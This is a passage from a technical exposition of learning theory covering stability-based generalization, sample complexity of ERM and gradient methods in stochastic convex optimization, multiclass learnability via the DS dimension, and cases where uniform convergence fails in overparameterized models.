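It remains to show that the penalty makes the rule stable. Adding (λ/2)‖h‖² to a convex function makes it λ-strongly convex, so its value at a distance r from the minimizer exceeds the minimum by at least λr²/2. Let ĥ and ĥ′ be the penalized minimizers on S and S⁽ⁱ⁾, a distance r apart. The objective on S⁽ⁱ⁾ is no larger at ĥ′ than at ĥ. The objective on S differs only in one example, which has weight 1/m, and the loss is 1-Lipschitz, so the objective on S is at most 2r/m larger at ĥ′ than at ĥ. By strong convexity, the difference is also at least λr²/2. Hence r ≤ 4/(λm), and the rule is stable with β = 4/(λm).

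For any fixed h* in the unit ball, the penalized minimum on S is at most L_S(h*) + λ/2. Hence

E L_D(ĥ) ≤ L_D(h*) + λ/2 + 4/(λm)

Increasing λ makes the rule more stable but biases it more towards 0. With m examples and λ = √(8/m), the expected excess risk is at most 2.83/√m, so 800 examples are enough to keep it to at most 0.1, even in infinitely many dimensions.

This proof is not uniform by the replacement test. It compares the rule's output only with the rule's output on a neighbouring sample, and it gives no bound for a hypothesis chosen from H in some other way. No such bound could exist in the example, because the hidden direction has a gap of one half.

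The penalty here does not have the other usual interpretation, as a substitute for a limit on the norm that gives uniform convergence over a smaller class. In a ball of radius r, the hidden direction still has a gap of r/2. No single radius suits every distribution either, because a distribution centred at 0 may require r to shrink to 0, while one centred at distance 1 requires r = 1.

The same argument shows that strict consistency is too strong a requirement. Adding ¼‖h‖² to the loss itself makes it ½-strongly convex, so ERM is stable and learns the problem for every distribution of (x, α). These include distributions with x far from 0, so no hypothesis dominates. When x = 0, the point at distance 0.4 from the origin along a hidden coordinate has a risk of 0.24 and an empirical risk of 0.04. So on every sample with a hidden coordinate, the lowest empirical risk among hypotheses with a risk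 of at least c = 0.2 is at most 0.04, but strict consistency requires it to approach 0.2.

### One pass through the data

Stochastic gradient descent learns these problems by a different argument. It starts at h₁ = 0 and takes the observations one at a time. After observing z_t, it moves h_t a step of size η against the gradient g_t of the loss on z_t, and returns to the nearest point of the ball if it has left it. (At a kink in the loss, any slope that keeps the tangent below the function will do.)

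Each step changes the squared distance to h* in a predictable way:

‖h_{t+1} − h*‖² ≤ ‖h_t − h*‖² − 2η g_t·(h_t − h*) + η²

By convexity, g_t·(h_t − h*) is at least ℓ(h_t, z_t) − ℓ(h*, z_t). Summing over all m steps with η = 1/√m gives

(1/m) Σ [ ℓ(h_t, z_t) − ℓ(h*, z_t) ] ≤ 1/√m

This holds for every sequence of observations, even one an opponent chooses. Only the next step, called online-to-batch conversion, uses probability. The iterate h_t depends on z₁, ..., z_{t−1} but not on z_t, so the expectation of ℓ(h_t, z_t) equals the expected risk of h_t. The average risk of the iterates is therefore within 1/√m of the lowest risk, in expectation. Since the loss is convex, the risk of the average iterate is no higher than their average risk. For an expected excess risk of 0.1, 100 examples are enough.

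If the loss is not convex, the learner can return one of the iterates at random, and the expected risk is the same average. Neither version uses a union bound. But a learner who tries to pick the best iterate by testing all of them on held-out data has to apply the finite-class bound to the iterates. For 1,000 iterates and 95% confidence, the numerator of the bound contains ln 40,000 ≈ 10.6, compared with ln 40 ≈ 3.7 for a single iterate.

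The same thing happens when a learner turns a bound on expected risk into one that holds with high confidence. Suppose a rule has an expected excess risk of 1/√m, losses lie between 0 and 1, and the learner wants an excess of at most 0.1 with 99% confidence. With Markov's inequality alone, the learner needs a million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a method that needs fewer. The learner trains the rule on several separate parts of the sample, then picks the output with the lowest loss on a final part. With five runs of 2,956 examples each, the chance that every run has an excess above 0.05 is at most 0.7%. Comparing the five outputs with a union bound takes about 6,400 more examples, for a total of about 21,000.

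Some rules need such a correction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues construct a problem in which ERM fails completely with probability of order 1/√m, so its expected excess risk falls at that rate. To keep the probability of failure below δ, ERM then needs a sample size proportional to 1/δ², whereas for any learnable classification problem the dependence is on ln(1/δ).

### Stability characterizes learnability

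Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a problem in the general setting is learnable exactly when there is a stable rule whose empirical risk approaches the minimum in expectation, at a common rate for all distributions. Stability here is slightly weaker than above and requires only that the change in loss from replacing one example, averaged over the m positions in the sample, tend to 0 for all samples.

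One direction follows from the identity for the expected gap. If the rule's average change is at most β and its expected empirical risk is within η of the minimum, its expected excess risk is at most β + η.

For the other direction, suppose that some rule A learns the problem. Let A′ apply A to only the first √m examples. A′ still learns, but more slowly. It is stable because replacing an example has no effect unless the example is among the first √m, which are a fraction 1/√m of the sample. Its empirical risk is close to its risk because its output does not depend on the remaining examples, which are almost all of the sample.

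The last step is to show that A′ nearly minimizes the empirical risk. If A is run on a much smaller sample drawn at random from S, its output has nearly the lowest empirical risk on S, because A learns under every distribution, including the uniform distribution on S. But a small sample drawn from S almost never repeats an example, so it is also an ordinary sample from D, and the output has nearly the lowest risk under D. The lowest empirical risk and the lowest risk must therefore be close. Since the risk of A′ is near the lowest risk, its empirical risk is near the lowest empirical risk.

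The conversion uses data inefficiently. With m = 10,000 examples, the guarantee that A′ nearly minimizes the empirical risk depends on how well A does with m^(1/4) = 10. The theorem also concerns only whether a good rule exists. In classification, every rule that nearly minimizes the empirical risk learns a learnable class, but in the general setting some of these rules can fail, and exact ERM may be one of them. An earlier conference paper by Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting*, showed that ERM learns a problem exactly when deleting an example has, on average, a vanishing effect on the loss at that example. Unlike earlier proofs that stability is necessary, the paper's proof does not use uniform convergence.

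### How many examples ERM needs

The hidden-coordinate construction needs a dimension exponential in the number of examples. *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, 2016) reduces this to a linear dimension by hiding directions instead of coordinates. In d dimensions, there are 2^(d/6) unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are at most ½. Each example selects a random half of these vectors, and the loss of h is the larger of ½ and its largest inner product with a selected vector. With at most d/6 examples, the probability that some vector is never selected is above ½. Such a vector has an empirical risk of ½, which is the minimum, but a population risk of ¾.

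Feldman also proved that uniform convergence needs on the order of d/ε² examples, and ERM at least d/ε + 1/ε². Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that the lower figure is enough for every ERM rule, up to a logarithm. For 1-Lipschitz convex losses on the unit ball, with d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the orders of magnitude are:

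| Goal | Order of the sample size | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence | d/ε² | 100,000,000 |
| Every ERM rule succeeds | d/ε + 1/ε² | 1,010,000 |
| Penalized ERM or one pass of gradient steps succeeds | 1/ε² | 10,000 |

The proof by Carmon and colleagues is uniform, but only over hypotheses that nearly minimize the empirical risk. It splits each loss into its tangent at h* and the loss's excess over that tangent. The excess is never negative, and for a bad hypothesis its expectation is at least of order ε. As in the realizable case, about 1/ε examples are enough to detect that such a quantity is not close to 0. A union bound over a finite net of the ball multiplies this number by d. The tangent part is linear, so it adds only 1/ε² examples in any dimension.

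Feldman's example has bad minimizers but also good ones, such as h = 0. He asked whether every minimizer can be bad in a dimension linear in the sample size m. *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) proves that it can, using 6m dimensions divided into two blocks. The loss pulls the first block towards a record of which observations occurred, and a convex term linking the blocks pulls the second towards a direction that those observations did not test. With probability at least one half, the minimizer is unique, and its excess risk is at least a constant, as is that of every hypothesis whose empirical risk is within order m^(−3/2) of the minimum. Stopping slightly short of the minimum therefore no longer helps. Penalized ERM comes within order m^(−1/2) of the minimum and succeeds. The question is open between these two levels.

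Ordinary gradient descent, which uses the whole sample at every step, can therefore overfit if it runs for too long. *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) shows that, in the worst case, gradient descent, like ERM, needs a number of examples linear in the dimension. Smaller steps avoid this. Burla and Livni cite a stability analysis in which m² steps of size m^(−3/2) give an excess risk of order 1/√m. With 10,000 examples, this means 100 million steps of size one millionth.

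Stochastic gradient descent is just as sensitive to reusing data. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025) proved in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that, with the step size that is optimal for one pass, a second pass over the same data can raise the risk to a constant. In the second pass, h_t already depends on z_t, so the online-to-batch argument no longer applies.

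Even the first pass is not always stable. *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (Schliserman, 2024) gives problems in which one pass achieves the best possible risk but leaves the empirical risk far above its minimum. This does not contradict the characterization, because penalized ERM is a stable rule for the same problems.

### Stable rules with high confidence

The bound β on the expected gap does not limit the gap on a particular sample. The obvious remedy is McDiarmid's inequality. If losses lie between 0 and 1, replacing one example changes the gap of a β-stable rule by at most 2β + 1/m, so with probability at least 1 − δ the gap exceeds its expectation by at most

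(2βm + 1) √( ln(1/δ) / 2m )

For penalized ERM with the λ chosen above, β = √(2/m), and the part of this bound that comes from β is 2√ln(1/δ). At 95% confidence, this part is about 3.5 for every m, so the bound is useless even though the expected gap tends to 0.

Between 2018 and 2020, Feldman, Vondrák, Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy reduced the contribution of β to order β ln m ln(1/δ). They left open whether the factor ln m was necessary. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, removed it, so the gap is at most of order

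β ln(1/δ) + √( ln(1/δ) / m )

The proof separates the ordinary sampling error from the interactions between examples. The earlier argument added up the interactions over about ln m groupings of the sample, while the new one bounds them all at once. The constants are still large. At 95% confidence, the stated moment bound gives penalized ERM a stability term of about 380/√m, so reducing that term to 0.1 takes about 14 million examples.

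The order of the bound cannot be improved further. *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) constructs a stable rule with bounded loss whose gap reaches this order, up to a constant, for every δ down to a value exponentially small in m.

For ERM with strongly convex losses, the stability argument bounds the expected excess risk by 4/(λm). Markov's inequality turns this into a bound of 4/(δλm) that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, which at 99% confidence is a hundred times larger. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suspected that ln(1/δ) could replace 1/δ. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, proved this with a bound of order ln(1/δ)/(λm) that does not depend on the dimension or require the loss to be smooth.

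## Many labels and leave-one-out arguments

Ordinary classification problems can also be learnable without uniform convergence when the number of possible labels is unbounded. Their loss counts mistakes, whereas the convex problems with this property have quite different losses.

### A label that reveals the hypothesis

Suppose every member of a secret society carries a card that lists all the members. Each example is a person, labeled with the list on their card, or "none" if they have no card. Each hypothesis corresponds to a possible membership list A. It gives the label A to everyone on the list and "none" to everyone else. If the population is infinite, the class contains a hypothesis for every list that is finite or leaves out only finitely many people. *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2013) describes this class in terms of sets and uses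 it to show how much two ERM rules can differ.

A cautious ERM rule returns the empty list until a card appears in the sample, and then returns the list on that card, which is exactly right. Before it sees a card, its error is the proportion of members in the population. The error exceeds ε only if members make up more than ε of the population and the sample misses all of them, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. So ln(1/δ)/ε examples are enough. For an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, that is 60 people, however large the population.

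When the sample contains no card, a reckless ERM rule instead returns the list of everyone outside the sample, which also fits the sample perfectly. Suppose the society has no members and the population is a million equally likely people. The reckless rule is wrong about everyone it has not seen, so it needs about three million examples to bring its error down to 5%. In an infinite population, no sample size m is enough for every distribution, because D may be uniform on 2m people, and the sample then misses at least half of them.

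Uniform convergence fails because the list of everyone outside the sample has an empirical risk of 0 and a risk of at least one half. The class is still learnable. No hypothesis dominates the others, since each list is the only perfect one for some distribution.

By the replacement test, the proof for the cautious rule is uniform over two hypotheses, the empty list and the true one. Daniely and colleagues suggest as a general principle that a good ERM rule considers only a few hypotheses for each target. They replace the growth function with the number of hypotheses that a particular rule can return when trained on different halves of a double sample. The rest of the 1971 argument then applies, but only to that rule.

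### Three extensions of the VC dimension

With more than two labels, there are several ways to define shattering.

The graph dimension is the size of the largest set of points that passes the following test. We fix one label at each point and require that, for every subset, some hypothesis gives the fixed label at exactly the points of that subset. For the society, we can fix the label "none" for everyone, since any group of people may be the non-members, so the graph dimension is the size of the population (in an infinite population, this works for every finite set). The graph dimension of a class equals the VC dimension of its losses, so uniform convergence holds exactly when the graph dimension is finite. Daniely and colleagues prove that it also determines the sample complexity of the worst ERM rule in the realizable case, up to a factor of ln(1/ε).

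The Natarajan dimension is the size of the largest set of points for which we can choose two different labels at each point and the class produces every combination of them. It is 1 for the society, because a list on one person's card determines everyone else's label. A class of infinite Natarajan dimension is not learnable, by the same coin argument as for two labels. With K labels, the graph dimension is at most 4.67 log₂ K times the Natarajan dimension. So for finite K, either both dimensions are finite or both are infinite, and uniform convergence remains equivalent to learnability. Natarajan asked in 1989 whether a finite Natarajan dimension is enough for learnability when K is unbounded.

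In 2014, Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz proposed a third dimension, now called the DS dimension. It is the largest d for which the class's labelings of some d points include a pseudo-cube. A pseudo-cube on d points is a finite, nonempty set of labelings such that, for each labeling and each point, the set contains another labeling that differs only at that point. With two labels, the only pseudo-cube on d points is the set of all 2^d labelings, so the DS dimension equals the VC dimension.

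With three labels at each of two points, a smaller pattern is possible:

(a, p), (b, p), (b, q), (c, q), (c, r), (a, r)

Each pair shares its first label with one other pair and its second label with another, so the set of pairs is a pseudo-cube. But no two first labels both appear with the same two second labels, so the Natarajan dimension is 1.

A learner fails when the true labeling is a random member of a pseudo-cube, just as it fails with coin-flip labels on a shattered set. Even if it knew the labels of all the other points, at least two labels would be equally likely at an unseen point. The pseudo-cube must be finite so that one can draw from it uniformly. *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability* (Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues, 2022) describes a learnable class of DS dimension 1 in which every hypothesis has a neighbour at every point. Every hypothesis can have these neighbours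 only because the class is infinite.

"A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability" proves that a class is learnable exactly when its DS dimension is finite. It also answers Natarajan's question in the negative, with a class that has Natarajan dimension 1 and infinite DS dimension. The construction comes from topology. In one small case, 54 triangles cover a closed surface, and their 27 corners are coloured with three colours so that every triangle has one corner of each colour. If each colour stands for a point and each corner for a label, every triangle is a labeling of three points. Triangles that share a side differ in exactly one label, so the triangles form a pseudo-cube.

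### Predicting by orienting a graph

The theory of the DS dimension grew out of a prediction method that David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth developed for two labels. For example, the labels could be "win" and "lose" in a raffle with at most one winning ticket. Each hypothesis labels either one ticket or no ticket as the winner. This class has VC dimension 1, since two tickets cannot both win.

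On three tickets, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the class produces four labelings: 000, 100, 010 and 001. These are the vertices of the one-inclusion graph. An edge joins two labelings that differ at exactly one ticket, so the only edges are those from 000 to each of the other three.

Suppose the learner knows that the first two tickets lost and has to predict the third. The labelings that fit are 000 and 001, the two ends of an edge. Predicting means choosing one end, so a prediction rule amounts to an orientation of the graph, which puts an arrow on every edge. If all arrows point to 000, the rule predicts a loss. If the learner instead knows that the first ticket won, only 100 fits, so the learner has no choice to make.

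The out-degree of a labeling is the number of arrows that point away from it. If we hide each point in turn and predict its label from the rest, the number of mistakes is the out-degree of the true labeling. For example, if 001 is the truth, the rule is wrong only when the third ticket is hidden, and this mistake corresponds to the one arrow leaving 001.

This count, the leave-one-out error, gives a bound on the expected risk. The m training examples and the test example are m + 1 independent draws from D, so every one of them is equally likely to be the test example. We can therefore draw all m + 1 first and then pick the test example at random. The graph depends only on the m + 1 points, so the arrows are the same whichever point we pick. If no labeling has an out-degree above M, at most M of the m + 1 choices lead to a mistake. Hence

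P( the prediction is wrong ) ≤ M/(m + 1)

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that every class of VC dimension d has an orientation with M ≤ d, so the expected risk is at most d/(m + 1). For the medium-build rectangles, 39 examples are enough for an expected risk of at most 10%.

This proof uses only the true labeling and the arrows around it, without a supremum over H or a union bound. It also fails the replacement test, since it gives no bound for any other hypothesis that fits the sample.

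### A rule that is good only on average

An expected risk of d/(m + 1) still allows a much larger risk on rare samples. Markov's inequality bounds the risk by d/((m + 1)δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. For the rectangles, this bound requires 799 examples to guarantee an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, and 39,999 with 99.9% confidence. Warmuth conjectured in 2004 that the one-inclusion rule does much better, with a sample complexity of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε.

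*The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) refuted the conjecture, and the raffle can illustrate the argument. The tickets are numbered from 1 to 2m, and all of them lose. For simplicity, we assume the sample consists of m different tickets. On any m + 1 tickets, one arrow may point away from the all-lose labeling without raising the largest out-degree above 1. The aim is to place these arrows so that the mistakes are concentrated in a few samples.

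We call a sample bad if its ticket numbers add up to a chosen remainder modulo 2m + 1. Two different samples inside the same set of m + 1 tickets each leave out a different ticket, so their sums differ by less than 2m + 1 and they can't both be bad. For every bad sample and every unseen ticket, we can therefore point the arrow towards "the unseen ticket wins" without needing two such arrows in one graph. After a bad sample, the rule predicts a win for every unseen ticket and is wrong on about half the population. For some remainder, at least a fraction 1/(2m + 1) of samples are bad, so with 1,000 examples the error is about 50% with a probability of about 1 in 2,000. Warmuth's conjecture would put the error at that confidence level at around 1%, up to a constant.

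Aden-Ali and colleagues extend this to most classes of practical interest, including half-planes, and show that the guarantee from Markov's inequality is essentially the best possible in general. Some orientations still achieve the optimal bound. One example is the orientation in the raffle where all arrows point to the all-lose labeling. Another is the orientation that corresponds to the learner returning the smallest rectangle around the men of medium build.

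### Optimal votes that use uniform convergence

By the time of the refutation, another method had already reached the order that Warmuth conjectured, which no learner can improve by more than a constant. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, avoided the extra logarithm of arbitrary perfect fits with a majority vote, building on work by Hans Simon. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" and refers to learning with an ε and a δ.)

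The idea is to bound how often two hypotheses are wrong together. Let g have risk r, and let h be any hypothesis that fits a fresh sample of m examples perfectly. About rm of these examples fall where g is wrong. Since h is right about all of them, the usual bound for perfect fits limits its error rate within that region to the order of (d ln(rm/d) + ln(1/δ))/(rm). Multiplying by r gives the probability that both are wrong:

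(d ln(rm/d) + ln(1/δ)) / m

If r is already of order d/m, the logarithm is only a constant.

Hanneke applies this recursively. The algorithm sets aside three blocks of data and calls itself three times on the remaining examples. Each call leaves out one block, and all its voters train on the other two. By induction, the majority vote within each call has a risk of the right order, and it is independent of the block it left out, so it can serve as g. If the overall vote is wrong about a point, at least one of the three votes is wrong there, and at least a quarter of the voters in the other two calls are wrong too. If we pick one of the three votes at random and then a random voter from the other two calls, both are therefore wrong with probability at least 1/12. The overall risk is thus at most 12 times the average joint error of such pairs.

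The final classifier may lie outside H, but its analysis still relies on uniform convergence. The bound on h holds for every perfect fit in H at once, because the voters may be any hypotheses that fit their data.

Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, studied a much simpler vote, which splits the sample into three parts, trains one perfect fit on each and takes the majority. They proved that its expected risk is optimal and conjectured that its risk is also optimal with high probability. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved the conjecture. The vote is wrong only where at least two of its three members are wrong, so they bound the overlap between two independent error regions. Their proof again uses a VC bound that holds for every error region containing no sample points.

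### Optimal votes without uniform convergence

A proof that allows any rule that fits its sample perfectly to be a voter does not extend to an unbounded number of labels. In the secret society, three reckless voters are all wrong about anyone none of them has seen. *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses one-inclusion rules as the voters instead.

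Their method trains a rule on the first t examples, for every t from m/4 to m − 1, and takes a majority vote. The example in position t + 1 is a fresh test of the rule trained on the first t, which gets it wrong with probability at most d/(t + 1). Over the whole sample, these probabilities add up to about d ln m, which would bring back a logarithm. Over the last three quarters they add up to only about d ln 4, or 1.4d, however large m is. A separate argument, for sums in which each term may depend on the earlier ones, turns this expected number of mistakes into a bound on the average risk of the voters that holds with high probability. Where the vote is wrong, at least half the voters are wrong, so the vote's risk is at most twice their average. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

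9.64 (d + ln(2/δ)) / m

The protection comes from averaging. A bad sample of one particular length spoils one voter out of 3m/4.

This proof uses only the facts that the rule's leave-one-out error is at most d on every realizable sample and that its predictions do not depend on the order of the training examples. It does not depend on how other hypotheses in H behave. The constant is also small. For the rectangles, an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence requires about 740 examples, compared with 880 from the general VC bound. With the constant of ten million that Rawal and Zhivotovskiy state for the three-way vote, it would require about 700 million.

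The theorem also gives optimal bounds for classes whose hypotheses leave some inputs unlabeled, another setting where uniform convergence can fail.

### How many examples many labels require

With more than two labels, an edge of the one-inclusion graph may contain many labelings. The rule chooses one of them, so an edge with k labelings adds k − 1 to the total out-degree. The density of the graph is this total divided by the number of labelings. If the density is at most M for every finite set of labelings that the class produces, some orientation has no out-degree above M.

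Brukhim and colleagues did not have a good bound on the density. From the DS dimension d, they derived only that a rule trained on d examples errs with probability at most d/(d + 1), which is barely better than always being wrong. They therefore combined many such rules to produce a short list of possible labels for each input, and then learned to choose from the list. The resulting sample complexity grew as d^1.5.

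In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, Pabbaraju (2026) proved that the density is at most d, as Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz had conjectured in 2014. The proof builds on an algebraic result from *An Optimal Sauer Lemma Over k-ary Alphabets* (2026). If W is a finite set of labelings of n points, with the labels written as numbers, then every real-valued function on W is a weighted sum of products of powers of the labels, where each product involves at most d of the points.

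The functions on W form a space of dimension |W|, so we can choose |W| of these products as a basis. A product that does not involve a given point i has the same value on all the labelings in an edge at i, so the basis contains at most as many such products as there are edges at i. The number of basis products that do involve i is therefore at least |W| minus the number of edges at i, which is exactly what those edges contribute to the total out-degree. Summing over all points shows that the total out-degree is at most the number of times that points occur in the basis products. That number is at most d|W|, so the density is at most d.

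This, combined with the vote over one-inclusion rules, gives a realizable sample complexity of at most 9.64 (d + ln(2/δ))/ε, even with infinitely many labels. An earlier lower bound matches it up to a constant. The result also implies a sample compression scheme that keeps on the order of d ln m examples. Pabbaraju shows that some classes need that many, whereas with two labels the number need not grow with m.

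In the agnostic case, the Natarajan dimension matters again. *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (2025) separated the cost of realizable learning from the cost of coping with noise, and with Pabbaraju's bound the sample complexity is, up to logarithms,

d_DS/ε + (d_N + ln(1/δ))/ε²

where d_DS and d_N are the DS and Natarajan dimensions. In the proof of a related bound, *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) explains that the DS dimension controls whether the correct label is among the candidates at all, and the Natarajan dimension controls the difficulty of choosing between candidates. For a class with d_DS = 1,000 and d_N = 1, at 95% confidence and ignoring constants and logarithms, the first term is 100,000 and the second about 40,000 when ε = 0.01. When ε = 0.001, they are one million and about four million, so at high precision most of the examples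 go to choosing between candidates.

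## Overparameterized models, where uniform convergence can provably fail

Uniform convergence may fail simply because the class contains hypotheses that a sensible learner would never return. Norm bounds for neural networks are meant to exclude these hypotheses. Nagarajan and Kolter asked how much excluding them could achieve at best. They found problems in which an algorithm makes almost no errors on new data, yet two-sided uniform convergence gives a useless bound even over just the hypotheses that the algorithm returns. The models in these problems are overparameterized, meaning they have more adjustable parameters than training examples.

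### The smallest class that still gives a guarantee

Fix an algorithm and a distribution D, and let h_S be the algorithm's output on the sample S. Choose any set T of typical samples that has probability at least 1 − δ, and let H_T contain the outputs h_S for all S in T. Uniform convergence over these outputs gives the bound

sup over S in T, sup over h in H_T, of |L_D(h) − L_S(h)|

The tightest algorithm-dependent bound, ε_alg(m, δ), is the smallest value that any choice of T can achieve. T may be chosen with complete knowledge of the algorithm and of D, which no real analyst has. The resulting class can't be made smaller without losing the algorithm's output on some typical sample. A class defined by a limit on a norm contains other hypotheses as well, so a two-sided bound over it can only be larger.

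Theorem 3.1 of Nagarajan and Kolter states that for every ε > 0, δ < ¼ and sample size m, there is a linear classification problem where the learned classifier's generalization gap is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, but ε_alg(m, δ) is at least 1 − ε.

### Memorized noise in a linear classifier

In this problem, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two parts. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed low-dimensional vector of length 1/√m. The noise part z has n coordinates, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 32/n, so its squared length is close to 32 regardless of the label.

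The learner starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step per example, which adds y times the input to the weights. After m examples, the signal weights are 2mu and the noise weights are the sum of the y_i z_i. The classifier classifies an example correctly when its score, y times the output, is positive.

The signal contributes 2mu·2u = 4 to every score. The noise weights contain each training example's own noise vector, which adds its squared length, about 32, to that example's score. The other examples' noise vectors are almost perpendicular to it and add little. A new example's noise vector is not in the weights, so its noise contributes only these small terms.

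| Point | Signal | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise negated | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

With 1,000 examples and a million noise coordinates, the small terms together have a standard deviation of 32√(m/n), or about 1. A new example gets a negative score only if their sum falls below −4, which happens about once in 26,000 cases, so the classifier is almost always right on new examples. But if we negate the noise in every training example and keep the labels, the same classifier gets all 1,000 wrong.

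The negated sample S′ is as probable as S, because a normal distribution with mean 0 is symmetric. A two-sided bound therefore has to allow for S′ as well as S. The classifier trained on S has an empirical risk of 1 on S′, although its risk is nearly 0.

The usual norm bound fails here too. The weight vector has length 6√m and the inputs have length about 5.7, so even with γ set to the typical training score of 36, the complexity term 2BR/(γ√m) is about 1.9 at every sample size. This calculation doesn't rule out a useful bound based on a cleverer description of the weights, but Theorem 3.1 does for two-sided bounds.

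This is consistent with the fundamental theorem. Half-spaces in a million dimensions have a VC dimension of about a million, so 1,000 examples are far too few for the VC bound. The problem also changes with m, since the signal gets shorter as the sample grows. If n stays at a million while m rises to 10,000, the error rises to about 11%. Nagarajan and Kolter regard this as an artefact. If the learner also had to estimate the signal direction from the examples, the error from that estimate would fall as m grew, and with enough noise coordinates it would dominate the total error.

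### Why discarding rare samples does not help

The definition of ε_alg allows us to discard samples with a total probability of δ, which is too little to discard the negated ones. Every sample is the negation of another, so to separate S from S′ in every pair, T would have to leave out at least one of the two, and therefore at least half of all samples by probability.

The formal proof is a union bound over four events, each with probability at most δ:

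- S is not in T.
- S′ is not in T. (S′ has the same distribution as S.)
- The generalization gap of h_S is above ε.
- h_S gets some example in S′ right.

If δ is below ¼, these probabilities add up to less than 1, so some sample avoids all four events. For that sample, h_S belongs to H_T, S′ belongs to T, and the gap of h_S on S′ is at least 1 − ε. With δ = 0.05, at least 80% of samples avoid all four events.

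A bound that assigns a different number to each hypothesis also fails, because most samples are affected. Its value for h_S must hold for every sample in T, including S′, so it is close to 1 for most learned classifiers. Nagarajan and Kolter show that this argument applies to PAC-Bayes bounds, and that counting small margins as mistakes does not help. They also prove the same result for an infinitely wide network with exponential activation functions, in which only the output weights are trained. There the number of noise coordinates only has to grow like ln m.

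### Two spheres

For an ordinary network, Nagarajan and Kolter relied on an experiment. Each input lay on one of two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, centred at the origin with radii 1 and 1.1, and its label was the sphere it lay on. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 ReLU units (which replace negative values with 0) on m examples, with m ranging from about 4,000 to 65,000, until it classified 99% of them with a margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly as 1/√m.

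They then moved every training point along its ray from the origin to the other sphere and changed its label to match. If the two spheres are equally likely, the moved sample has the same distribution as the original. The network misclassified every moved point, even when there were about 60,000 of them. Given this observation, the rest of the proof is the same as before.

Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, proved that the effect also occurs in infinitely wide ReLU networks, and found its cause. If only the output layer has a bias (a constant added to its result), the network's output along any ray from the origin starts at the same value c and changes linearly with distance.

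Suppose the network has learned to output exactly +1 on the inner training points and −1 on the outer ones. On the ray through an inner training point, the line goes from c at the origin to 1 at radius 1, so at radius 1.1 it has reached 1.1 − 0.1c. This is negative, as it should be, only if c is above 11. The same calculation for an outer training point requires c to be above 10. So if c is below 10, the network misclassifies every moved point. On a ray without a training point, the line only has to cross zero somewhere between the two radii, which is possible even if c is small, so the network can still do well on new points.

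A larger output bias or a sample above a critical size removes the effect. With an outer radius of 2, the thresholds for c drop to 1 and 2, which fits Nagarajan and Kolter's observation that the network then classifies the moved points perfectly. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that the failure comes from combining this dataset with an architecture that relies more on direction than distance, and not from a deeper problem with neural networks. They doubt that it matters for realistic data, where direction is informative.

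### Good predictors that look bad

In all these examples, the large gap occurs for an excellent classifier that does badly on one unlucky sample. These classifiers do not violate the one-sided property, which is enough to guarantee low risk. Bartlett and Long (2020) made this objection in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*. In their view, the theorem shows that uniform convergence cannot guarantee that a predictor is poor, but people seldom want such a guarantee.

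Nagarajan and Kolter state that their theorem covers only two-sided bounds. They add that existing techniques in effect bound both sides and are not easy to make one-sided. Ebtekar and colleagues note that some methods control the harmful side much more tightly than the other.

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) explain in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* that the argument cannot be extended to one-sided bounds. Suppose an algorithm's output has risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, and let T be the set of all samples for which the output's risk is at most ε. Every hypothesis in H_T then has risk at most ε, so L_D(h) − L_S(h) is at most ε on every sample. So one-sided uniform convergence over the outputs holds whenever the algorithm succeeds. But this can't explain why the algorithm succeeds, because we had to know that it does to choose T.

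A useful proof would describe the class differently, for instance by a limit on the norm. But one-sided convergence can fail over such a class, as it does in a regression problem.

### Fitting noisy labels in regression

Zhou and colleagues study linear regression with squared loss. The label is a linear function of a few signal coordinates plus noise of variance σ², so no predictor has risk below σ². Each input also has a huge number of junk coordinates, which are unrelated to the label and have total variance λ. The learner returns the shortest weight vector that fits every noisy label exactly.

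This sounds like a recipe for overfitting, but the predictor is nearly optimal. With enough junk coordinates, the junk vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular, so the learner can correct the prediction on one example without affecting the others. If the signal weights v leave residuals r_i, fitting them exactly takes junk weights with a squared length of Σ r_i²/λ. The learner therefore minimizes

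‖v‖² + (1/λ) Σ r_i²

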